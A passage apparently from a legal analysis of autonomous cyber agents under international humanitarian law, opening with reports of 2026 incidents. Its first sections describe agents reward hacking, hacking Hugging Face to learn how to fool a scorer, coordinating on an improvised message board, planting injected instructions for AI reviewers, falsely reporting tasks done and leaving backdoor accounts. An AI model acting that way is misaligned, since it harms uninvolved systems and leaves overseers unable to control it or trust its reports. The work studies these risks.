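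This kind of error is hard to notice because the agent is doing roughly what its operator asked. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. AISI noticed its own problem sooner, on 28 July, three days after the misconduct began. Its security team spotted unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions as they ran.

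### Training that rewarded the wrong thing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the grader gives a high score to a shortcut, the model learns the shortcut. Earning reward this way, without doing the task as its designers intended, is called reward hacking.

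OpenAI gives two examples from its own training runs. It asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, which the agent could only test from outside. The agent gained access to where the original was stored and copied it, and the grader rewarded the result. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no setting for that. It gave itself full control of the machine and used that to change the time, which also earned a reward. When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run behind its most persistent research model, it found that such out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on.

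That model was the main one involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with its usual cyber safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

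Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. About 1,200 agents found each other through an unauthorised message board they had improvised inside a service for downloading software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

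According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a test system that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Neither Hugging Face nor Modal's customer had any connection to the agents' assigned targets.

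The agents broke in mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without exploiting anything. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject codes obtained that way, so they tried to learn how to fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer in their written reasoning. The scorer didn't actually read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated codes.

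It is hard to blame unclear instructions for the agents' hacking of Hugging Face. The instructions specified which flaw the agents could use, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the hacking was an intended part of the task. One agent reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents held back. One avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

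The investigators acknowledge a weakness in these findings. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Its analysis contained errors and tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The broad outline is much more reliable than the counts of motives because it also rests on the messages themselves and the records of the companies involved.

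OpenAI learned of the attack late. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by ExploitGym agents on 27 June, but the staff on call said the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

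Misconduct was more likely when tasks were difficult and when agents had more time to reason. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22 percent of the 898 tasks but 93 percent of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join the board. Both conditions are a problem for military use, because a defended enemy network is a very hard target and an armed force would want an agent that keeps trying for days.

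Better instructions may still help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and software from its commercial products. The AISI replays, which seem to conflict with this result, tested a different intervention. AISI told the model a fact about its target, whereas OpenAI's standing instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. An operator would probably do better to state limits on conduct than to rely on the agent to infer them from the facts.

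Flawed training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves in unrelated areas. For instance, a model trained only to write insecure code without warning the user may begin to give hostile or deceptive answers about other subjects. A military developer might train an agent intensively to deceive defenders and destroy data, and find that it also deceives its operator. In the Hugging Face break-in, some of the agents' behaviour spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had taught it. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and thinks that they generalised from this to improvising their own channels. But the break-in isn't a clear example of emergent misalignment, because the agents were still trying to pass their tests and there was little sign that they aimed to deceive people at OpenAI.

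### Manipulation by the defender or by what the agent reads

A language model receives its orders and everything else it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Someone who can add text to what an agent reads may therefore be able to give it orders, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a defender could write in a file on a server that the operator has changed the target list. Unlike a decoy, which gives an agent false evidence about a machine, an injected instruction can change what the agent is trying to do.

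Agents can also plant such instructions. During the AISI test, Mythos 5 hid some in its code for any AI coding assistant that might review it.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how easily outsiders could influence AI agents. They set up six agents, four built on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. In some of the paper's eleven main case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or passed unsafe practices to other agents. The agents also resisted some attempts to misuse them, such as a request to help forge emails.

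One agent was supposed to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, so it disabled its entire email program. It did not properly check whether the secret was gone. A cyber agent could make a similar mistake in a shared data centre. If it could not shut down the one virtual machine its operator had named, it might shut down the whole server, including civilian customers' machines.

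In several of the case studies, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. In a military operation, the agent's report may be its operator's only information from inside the enemy's network, so the operator might believe that the agent had disabled a radar and spared everything else when neither was true.

*Agents of Chaos* reports no failure rates, because the researchers were looking for ways to make the agents fail and one success was enough to demonstrate each. The agents were also general-purpose assistants with unreliable software, and people started most of their actions. A military developer would presumably harden its agents against outside instructions, but the attackers would be an enemy state's cyber forces, with far more than two weeks to prepare.

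### Agents influencing one another

An operator may launch many agents together so that some can search while others break in. The agents read one another's messages, and misconduct can spread through these messages without any outsider's involvement.

This probably happened in the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. A single agent issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its work on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that could be traced back to it. To gather information for the rest, some agents took risks that could ruin their own chances of passing. In the AISI test, too, one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found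 and used them.

The agents might have reached the same idea separately, since they ran on very similar models and often had impossible tasks, so the 90 percent figure doesn't prove that they influenced each other. The timing is better evidence, because Wijk and colleagues found that participation climbed from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent once an agent had confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. In the sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment from another agent or a division of labour as a reason, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

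These agents were trying to pass tests, and it is unclear whether a willingness to attack civilian systems in a war would spread the same way. If it did, having one agent check another's targets would be much less useful, because the checking agent might copy a teammate that had just attacked a doubtful machine without being penalized.

The cause can also be hard to find afterwards. Each agent's log might show only that it answered a reasonable-sounding request from a teammate. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and they may have taken the messages on the board as instructions.

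### Loss of control

Loss of control means the operator can no longer direct, stop or recall the agent. It need not cause the agent's first mistake, but it prevents anyone from correcting that mistake. If an agent wrongly selects a hospital's server as a target, the damage might continue for weeks when an operator able to intervene could have stopped it within a minute.

Even a simple program can escape its operator's control. The Morris Worm of 1988 copied itself from computer to computer, and within a day it had infected thousands of machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Its creator had no way to call it back. An agent working inside an enemy's network could also lose contact with its operator if the defenders closed the connection it used to communicate, or if the operator had sent it into a network with no outside connection. A more capable agent might copy itself to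 machines its operator doesn't know about, or obtain its own computing power, and keep running after the operator shut down the original.

Neither of the July incidents went that far. AISI ended its runs as soon as it understood the problem, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated environment around the test machines. OpenAI also had the ability to stop its agents at any time, but it couldn't use it for most of the attack because it didn't know there was anything to stop.

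The keys, code and accounts an agent leaves behind can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's staff then disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. In a war, an agent could leave accounts and back doors on a civilian company's machines, where the operator might be unable to remove them and other attackers could find them.

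### How often agents leave their scope

AISI's test comes closest to measuring how often hacking agents exceed their authority. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, and the remaining figures come from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
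| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Because the samples are small, the true rate for Mythos 5 in this exercise could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 percent, even if the runs were independent. On the same assumption, the other five models, which had no such cases, could have a combined rate of up to nearly 7 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were not fully independent: some agents found and used what others had left behind. An agent that attacks a real company in one run out of five would be unfit for use in war, but that figure comes from one model in one badly configured exercise.

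The other incidents are harder to turn into rates. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as its four, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, and in many the model had no internet access through which it could do harm. About 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents used the message board, which is a few percent, but more than 90 percent of those already on the board when the attack began joined in. The chance of a deviation depends so heavily on the circumstances that an average over many tests could badly mislead a commander about a particular operation.

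None of the agents was a military system or operating in a war. Developers often add that their safety filters were off, so the results do not represent their products. That is a good reason not to apply the figures to ordinary customers, but a much weaker reason not to apply them to armed forces, since a filter that blocks hacking would make an offensive agent useless. A military agent might behave better than these did because it had narrower training and stricter standing instructions, or worse because it faced harder targets and an enemy trying to mislead it.

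The tests also don't show how well an agent would choose targets under IHL. No agent had to tell a military server from a civilian one or apply the definition of a military objective. The testers had already chosen the target, and in the AISI and Hugging Face incidents the agents went wrong by attacking somebody else to succeed. In the air-defence operation, the civilians most at risk of such attacks would be the software suppliers, cloud companies and other customers whose systems could help the agent reach its target.

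## Whether hitting a civilian system by error breaches the rule of distinction

Suppose the agent in the air-defence operation mistakenly disables a clinic's server because the clinic's software fits the target profile. Whether this breaches the rule of distinction depends on how we read the Protocol, which says parties must "direct their operations only against military objectives" and must not make a civilian object "the object of attack". If these phrases refer to what the attacker aims at, the officer who launched the agent complied, because the officer aimed at an air-defence network. If they refer to what the attacker actually attacks, the officer breached the rule despite that aim, because the clinic's server is a civilian object.

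The agent hit the machine it had selected, but the selection was wrong. This is a different kind of accident from a bomb drifting off course and landing on a clinic.

### One attack or many

The best defence of the operator is Wood's (2026) article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* in the Texas National Security Review. Wood argues that distinction binds the people who attack, not their equipment. A rifle can't tell a soldier from a farmer, yet rifles are legal. On this view, critics who complain that autonomous weapons can't reliably recognise civilians are holding the weapon to a duty that the law places on its user.

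Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, and Wood assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood thinks using the drone complies with distinction, because the attacker directs it at the command centre just as they would the bomb. The civilian deaths are then incidental harm, which the proportionality rule governs. Since the drone kills fewer civilians than the bomb, the attacker may even have a duty to use it.

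Many people will feel that a drone shooting a cleaner is different from an explosion killing her, because the drone singles her out. Wood replies that attacks are "acts" of violence and only people can act. After launch, the drone executes a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory. The only attack is the one the human made against the command centre.

This is persuasive for a single building, but much less so for a search through a network. In the hypothetical data centre, the agent wrongly flags about 100 hosts while looking for 50 military servers. Those 100 machines are incidental losses inside a military objective if the target is the whole data centre, but if the targets are 50 separate servers, the agent has disabled 100 civilian objects that merely share a building with them. Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a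 populated area as one. The drafters were thinking of cities, but the same reasoning counts against an operator who treats a whole data centre as one target when the tool can pick out individual machines.

Wood's view also has an odd consequence. A soldier who clears a building has to judge each person before firing. If a drone clears it, the whole operation is one attack, and the attacker makes one judgement before the drone goes in. Killing a cleaner may therefore be evidence of a breach of distinction if the soldier does it, but only count as harm in the proportionality assessment if the drone does.

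Wood limits the argument to weapons reliable enough for their users to make defensible predictions, and in a note excludes systems that learn until nobody can predict them. A cyber agent built on a language model might not keep learning in that sense, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that its users may not be able to predict what it will do either.

The ICRC starts from the individual strike. It says users must be sure at launch of everything the weapon could hit, taking into account changes they can reasonably foresee before the strike. The strike on the clinic's server was possible and would have been unlawful, so on this view the operator should not have launched the agent without tighter limits.

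Taken literally, this standard would be very hard to meet, because any system that recognises targets will sometimes be wrong. But both positions depend on what the operator could foresee, so they are closer than they look. They disagree about an operator who foresees that some strikes will hit civilian objects by mistake. Wood would weigh those strikes against the military advantage, whereas the ICRC would require the operator to rule them out.

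### Honest and reasonable mistakes

The law is unsettled on whether a mistaken attack on civilians breaches distinction. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, found surprisingly little written on the question, more than four decades after the Additional Protocols took effect. One reason is that most real mistakes also involve careless checking. In 2015 the US military struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. An American general later told the Senate that the hospital "was mistakenly struck" (*Mistakes in War*, 2024). According to Pacholska, lawyers commonly regard the strike as a breach of both distinction and precaution, because the attackers had not taken all feasible precautions. It is harder to say whether an attacker who takes all feasible precautions and still hits civilians by mistake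 has breached distinction.

Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that hitting a civilian target breaches the rule even if the mistake was honest and reasonable. The Protocol's wording gives this some support, because "wilfully" appears in its definition of the war crime of attacking civilians but not in the basic rule. On this reading, a careful commander may escape punishment, but the state has still broken the law and may owe compensation.

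Pacholska thinks the opposite view, that a mistaken strike does not breach the rule, is defensible because "directing" an attack implies some intent. In 2005 the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but it found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. The UK High Court described distinction in 2017 as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", though arguably only in passing. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also include intent in the rule. Pacholska calls this support modest. She also rejects the popular argument that states usually compensate victims of mistakes without admitting liability, because they do the same after obvious violations.

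The Tallinn Manual experts took a similar view of cyber operations, in a passage quoted in HSE's *Mistake of Fact in International Law* (2020). They said that an attack on civilians in the "mistaken but reasonable belief" that they are lawful targets is still an attack, but is lawful if the attacker fully complied with the duty to verify the target. The limited state practice fits this view better than Gaeta's.

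The test of reasonableness comes largely from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had judged honestly on the information he had. Lawyers now apply the Rendulic rule to commanders generally, by asking what information was reasonably available when they decided. But it began as a rule about individual guilt, and Pacholska only assumes that a state can also rely on it.

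### What a known error rate changes

A mistake of fact requires a false belief. A pilot might bomb a hospital in the good-faith belief that it is a barracks. But an officer who sends the agent through the whole data centre has no belief about the clinic's server, and may know that about two thirds of the flagged machines will be civilian. With no false belief, the officer can't call the result a mistake and has to rely on Wood's argument that the 100 civilian machines are incidental harm.

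In the mapped segment, by contrast, nearly all the flagged machines are military, so the officer can reasonably believe that any one of them is a lawful target. If one turns out to belong to a clinic, the officer is in much the same position as a careful pilot acting on bad intelligence. The 36 percent chance of hitting at least one civilian machine was a real risk, but the law has never required attackers to be certain.

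Attackers must still make feasible checks on their targets even when their system has a low error rate. Pacholska imagines an automated gun that guards a military base. Villagers carrying machetes for protection run towards the base at night, and the gun's software classifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, they mistakenly confirm it, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska finds no breach, provided no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, the gun fires by itself, and Pacholska finds a breach of both distinction and precaution because the attackers skipped a feasible check. The same reasoning applies to an operator who lets a cyber agent proceed alone to save time when it could have reported each match and waited for approval.

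Knowledge of past errors also makes later ones harder to excuse. If the agent disabled a clinic during an exercise, its operator can hardly call the same error in wartime a surprise. This gives operators an incentive to avoid learning about errors. Talbert and Wolfendale make the related moral argument that few of the civilian deaths from American drone strikes were honest mistakes in a sense that excuses anyone, because the military's own practices distorted what its people knew. The legal test partly guards against this incentive, since information can be reasonably available to a commander who never asked for it.

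### The five causes in the data centre

The defence of mistake best fits deviations caused by false instructions. Suppose the officer tells the agent that a whole network segment belongs to the enemy's army, when a clinic has rented part of it since Tuesday. The officer has an ordinary false belief, and the legal question is whether anyone checked the tenants recently enough. The defence fits much less well when the instructions are incomplete. If the agent wrecks a software supplier's system to reach the air-defence servers, the error is that nobody thought about the supplier, rather than that anyone believed it was military. After the incidents of 2026, that failure of foresight is hard to excuse.

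Flawed training resembles a defect in a weapon. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from responsibility, but they treat a design flaw that the state overlooked differently. An agent that learned to cheat in training is doing what its training taught it to do, so it has not malfunctioned in that sense. Gaeta doubts that states could easily meet the strict conditions for *force majeure*, one of which is that the state did not assume the risk itself. An operator whose thorough tests in similar networks had shown no such behaviour would have a much better case than one whose tests had already shown it.

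If the defender plants text that tells the agent to treat the clinic as a target, the defender shares the blame, but the attacker still has its own duties. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that a state should answer for harm from known ways of manipulating AI because it can foresee them. Marques added that perhaps only an unprecedented technique would break the chain of causation. Planting instructions is already a well-known technique. Marques mainly discusses when a cyber operation counts as a use of force, but the point about foreseeability applies here too.

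Influence between agents mostly weakens the operator's claim to have checked the target. If a second agent confirmed that a clinic was military only because the first had said so, the operator had only one check. Whether the operator could reasonably rely on two checks depends on whether anyone had tested how easily the agents mislead each other.

An officer who has lost control of an agent and sees it shutting down a hospital is not mistaken about what is happening, but may have no lawful option left. The case then depends on whether it was reasonable to launch an agent that might become unreachable.

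### An agent sent only to spy

Suppose the agent's orders are only to copy radar data from a rented server. To get past a security product, it overwrites the firmware of a storage controller that a hospital also uses, and the hospital has to replace the hardware. Most of the Tallinn experts would consider that kind of damage enough to make the operation an attack. But nobody planned an attack, and the detailed precautions in Article 57(2)(a) bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

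On Wood's reasoning, there was probably no attack, because only people act and the only thing a person did was start an espionage operation. Gaeta treats whatever an autonomous weapon does as part of its user's attack, whether or not the user intended it. But this assumes that the user launched an attack, and the spy's operator did not.

A better approach is to consider whether damage was foreseeable at launch, whatever the operator called the mission. The Tallinn definition of an attack covers any cyber operation reasonably expected to cause damage, so if damage was foreseeable, the launch itself may have been an attack. An operator whose tests showed the agent regularly breaking shared equipment was deciding to attack by launching it, and owed all the precautions an attack requires. If the tests showed damage in one run out of 50, the answer is much less clear, because the definition sets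 no threshold of probability.

If nobody could reasonably have expected the damage, the rules on attacks probably did not apply. On the broad reading, the duty of constant care might still have applied, since it binds the parties and not just those who plan attacks. But a spy agency may deny that its work is a military operation. The rules on destroying enemy property might also protect the hospital, although they too were written for deliberate destruction. A state could exploit this gap by labelling its most aggressive agents as intelligence tools.

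A similar problem arises when civilians launch cyber agents. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, consider a civilian hacker who gives an agent a goal and walks away. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, which under the ICRC's guidance normally requires them to cause harm in one step or as an integral part of a specific operation. Someone who lays a mine meets this test because they fixed in advance what would set it off and what it would do. The hacker fixed little beyond the goal, and the agent's later decisions caused the harm. Saito and colleagues therefore think the current test would leave the hacker protected, which they consider a bad result. The spying agent's operator could make the same argument about causation, but it should carry less weight there. The test for civilians determines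 whom the enemy may kill, so there are good reasons to keep that category narrow, and those reasons don't apply to holding a state responsible.

### When the agent's conduct is the state's

A state is responsible for conduct that is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules of attribution in 2001. Article 4 of its text attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. Under Article 7, this applies even when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces.

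These rules were meant for people. They hold a state responsible even when its soldier ignores an order to spare a clinic, but an autonomous agent that ignores the same order is not a soldier. Bérénice Boutin, a legal scholar whose argument Gaeta describes and rejects, thinks the link between human conduct and the harm may be too weak for Article 4 to apply when nobody can intervene after launch. Boutin would instead apply the rule for private persons whom a state uses, and treat the system as acting under the state's direction and control.

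Gaeta regards the whole problem as a misunderstanding, because attribution is a legal operation that doesn't require proof that a person caused the breach. In Gaeta's view, an agent is a tool, so if members of the armed forces use one as part of their functions, the resulting attack is attributed to the state, however unpredictable the software was. Gaeta also warns that any other answer would let states blame opaque software for unlawful attacks, when outsiders already struggle to find out how armed forces choose their targets.

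Pacholska reaches the same result under current law, but by looking at the commander, whose decision to use the weapon is an act of the state. The drawback, in her view, is that holding the state responsible then always requires accusing a commander of a wrongful decision, even when the weapon had passed its legal review and the commander used it in conditions like those of its tests. For future weapons that can change their own rules of operation, she suggests treating the weapon itself as something like a state organ, though she is clear that this is not existing law.

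The choice between these theories matters most for the spying agent. If the agent is only a tool and the legal test applies to the commander's decision, the state's act was to launch an espionage operation, which may have been lawful. If the agent is like a state organ, its destruction of the hospital's controller is an act of the state, in excess of instructions, and nobody needs to find fault with the launch. Pacholska's proposal would therefore close much of the gap, but it would make states answer for harm that no person could have foreseen. That seems fair, since the state, not the hospital, chose to use the agent. But attribution alone would not settle whether the act was an attack, and few states are likely to accept this responsibility voluntarily.

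### Individual guilt

Criminal law is much more lenient. The war crime of attacking civilians has a physical part, the attack, and a mental part, what the accused knew and wanted. Gaeta thinks the user of an autonomous weapon always carries out the physical part, even when the weapon picks the wrong target, so a trial would mostly be about the user's state of mind.

International courts have applied different standards. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have accepted recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) about whether the victims were civilians. The International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that this standard excludes recklessness, and that an accused who did not want a result must at least have been virtually certain it would follow.

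In the mapped segment, an officer who accepts a 36 percent chance of hitting a civilian machine is far from virtually certain to hit one. In the wide search, if the errors are independent, the officer is virtually certain to disable civilian machines but doesn't know which ones. A prosecutor could argue that this meets even the ICC's test. The defence would reply, as Wood would, that the officer directed the attack at military servers. It could add that errors tend to cluster, so the officer could not be certain that the agent would hit any civilian machine.

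The ICC's list of war crimes is also shorter for civil wars. It includes attacks on civilians and hospitals but not on civilian objects in general, so disabling an ordinary company's servers in a civil war would not qualify as the crime of attacking civilian objects.

On 3 December 2025 the ICC prosecutor's office issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. According to the American Society of International Law, the policy affirms that the Court's statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not expand the Court's jurisdiction. A prosecutor's policy also can't change the mental element that the statute requires, so officers who launch a cyber agent carelessly are unlikely to be convicted in The Hague as direct perpetrators.

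Command responsibility gives prosecutors a lower standard to meet. A commander is liable if subordinates under their effective control commit crimes, and the commander knew or should have known and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. The doctrine applies in the ordinary way when a soldier uses an agent to commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias go further and treat the agent itself as the subordinate, because it works within a system of orders and supervision like a soldier. They also argue that it can commit the wrongful act even though it has no guilt of its own.

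They argue that a commander can't plead ignorance of the technology. Reports that the agent had misidentified a civilian network in training, or that its software was defective, would put the commander on notice. A failure to install an available update that helped the agent recognize civilian networks might do the same. They add that reasonable commanders would not send an agent where they can't control it, can't reliably predict what it will do or haven't tested it.

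The argument's weak point is its analogy between the agent and a soldier. The ICC's statute refers to crimes by "forces" under a commander's control, and it forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. If Gaeta is right that the agent is a tool, then the commander is the attacker and the prosecutor has to prove intent. Calling the same software a subordinate would let the prosecutor prove only negligence, and a defendant would have good grounds to object.

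Even if a court accepted the analogy, it would fail in the worst case, that of a rogue agent, which pursues a goal of its own outside the framework of command. Buchan and Tsagourias think that such an agent is no longer under effective control, so command responsibility can't arise. Their remark about reasonable commanders suggests blaming the commander for launching it, but the doctrine requires control around the time of the crime. An officer who takes over a unit after its agent has done damage is protected for the same reason, since international courts have generally refused to hold new commanders liable for crimes under their predecessors. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and would require a new commander who learns of such crimes to have the agent reprogrammed or withdrawn. If the agent left behind code that has yet to activate, they would require the commander to take all reasonable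 steps to stop it.

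## When a weapon counts as indiscriminate by nature

The officer's defences in the data centre case all assume that the agent was a lawful weapon. If the agent is indiscriminate by nature, the officer may not use it at all, even against a purely military target and after every feasible check. Unlike the proportionality rule, the ban on indiscriminate weapons makes no allowance for military advantage.

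### Aim and effects

A rifle can hit one chosen person, but a soldier who fires it blindly into a town breaks the law by using a lawful weapon indiscriminately. Article 51(4)(a) of Additional Protocol I forbids such attacks, which are not directed at a specific military objective. The next two subparagraphs concern the weapon or method itself. Article 51(4)(b) covers attacks whose means or method "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", and Article 51(4)(c) covers attacks whose means or method has effects that the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

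A weapon has to pass both tests. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), which defends autonomous weapons against calls for a ban, uses germs as its example of a weapon with uncontrollable effects. An army might deliver an infection accurately to an enemy barracks, but it couldn't stop it from spreading to the town next door.

Article 51(4) defines indiscriminate attacks rather than indiscriminate weapons, but the ban on such weapons is also customary law (Rule 71 in the ICRC's study), so it binds the United States too. Rule 105 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the same two tests to "means or methods of cyber warfare". "Methods" covers how a force uses its tools, so a type of operation could fail the tests even if the software had lawful uses elsewhere.

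Only some unwanted effects make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine an autonomous weapon that searches for dual-use computer systems and attacks them with malware likely to spread into civilian networks. They think this weapon would be unlawful in itself, but only if the malware caused injury or physical damage. On that view, an agent that spread everywhere but merely annoyed people would not be unlawful in itself.

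Lawyers also disagree about how many of a weapon's possible uses must be unlawful before the weapon itself is unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher begin with a very permissive test, under which a weapon is unlawful only if every possible use would pose an excessive risk to civilians. Their example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired at cities in the 1991 Gulf War. The Scud was far too inaccurate to use against cities, but Iraq could have used it lawfully against troops in open desert, so the missile itself was legal. The ICRC applies a much stricter test, under which a force must be able to use the weapon lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use.

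Schmitt and Thurnher move closer to the ICRC's view a few pages later, when they add that the test depends on the weapon's intended use. They accept that an autonomous weapon designed to attack people in cities would be indiscriminate if it couldn't tell civilians from fighters, even though it would endanger no civilians in an empty desert. They and the ICRC therefore both consider intended use, but they could still disagree about an agent intended for two settings, such as isolated military networks and commercial clouds. Schmitt and Thurnher might not count the agent as indiscriminate if it were safe to use in one setting, whereas the ICRC would want it to be safe in both.

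### The V-2, the Orkan and nuclear weapons

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol gives the V-2 as its example of a weapon that nobody could aim properly. Germany launched more than 3,000 of these rockets in 1944 and 1945, mostly at London and Antwerp, from up to about 320 kilometres away. They typically landed several kilometres from the aim point, so crews could not realistically aim at anything much smaller than a large city. If half of the rockets landed within 5 kilometres of the aim point, and the misses were spread evenly in all directions, a rocket aimed at a factory site 500 metres square had roughly a one in 450 chance of hitting it.

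The accuracy expected of weapons has changed since then. Schmitt and Thurnher think lawyers today would call many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War indiscriminate. Whether a weapon "cannot be directed" thus depends partly on what other weapons of the time can do. A court might compare an imprecise cyber agent with Stuxnet, which had a narrow target profile.

The best-known judgment on an indiscriminate weapon came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). On 2 and 3 May 1995, forces under Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. According to a witness in an ICTY hearing transcript, the Orkan's warhead opens at about 800 metres and ejects 288 bomblets. The bomblets destroy an area of about two hectares, according to Quimbee's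 *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić*, a case summary for law students. Martić said the targets were military.

The rockets were unguided, and Martić's forces fired them from about 50 kilometres away, close to their maximum range. The trial judges found that a rocket fired from that distance could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. A circle with that radius covers 314 hectares, so the bomblets from one rocket would hit less than 1 percent of the area where they might land. In 2007 they concluded that the Orkan was "incapable of hitting specific targets" and called it an indiscriminate weapon.

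But the judges based this on the rocket's characteristics together with the firing range "in this specific instance", and they stressed how densely populated Zagreb was. Firing the same rocket from much closer at a tank column on an empty plain might well have been lawful. Because the finding was partly about one use, the case supports a ban on the Orkan in all circumstances less clearly than the label "indiscriminate weapon" suggests.

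The problem with nuclear weapons is their effects more than their aim, since some missiles of the 1990s could land within a few hundred metres of their target. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states must never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict because of their blast, heat and radiation, but said it could not conclude that every use would be unlawful. The United Kingdom had argued that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a thinly populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians.

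That precedent makes it harder to show that cyber agents are indiscriminate by nature. If a few unusual settings were enough to prevent a general ruling against nuclear weapons, an agent's defenders need only point to a military network with no civilian connections.

### No agreed error rate

None of these sources gives a number that separates a lawful weapon from an indiscriminate one. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, asks whether an autonomous weapon would become indiscriminate at an error rate of 50 or 70 percent, and finds wide disagreement about how much error is tolerable.

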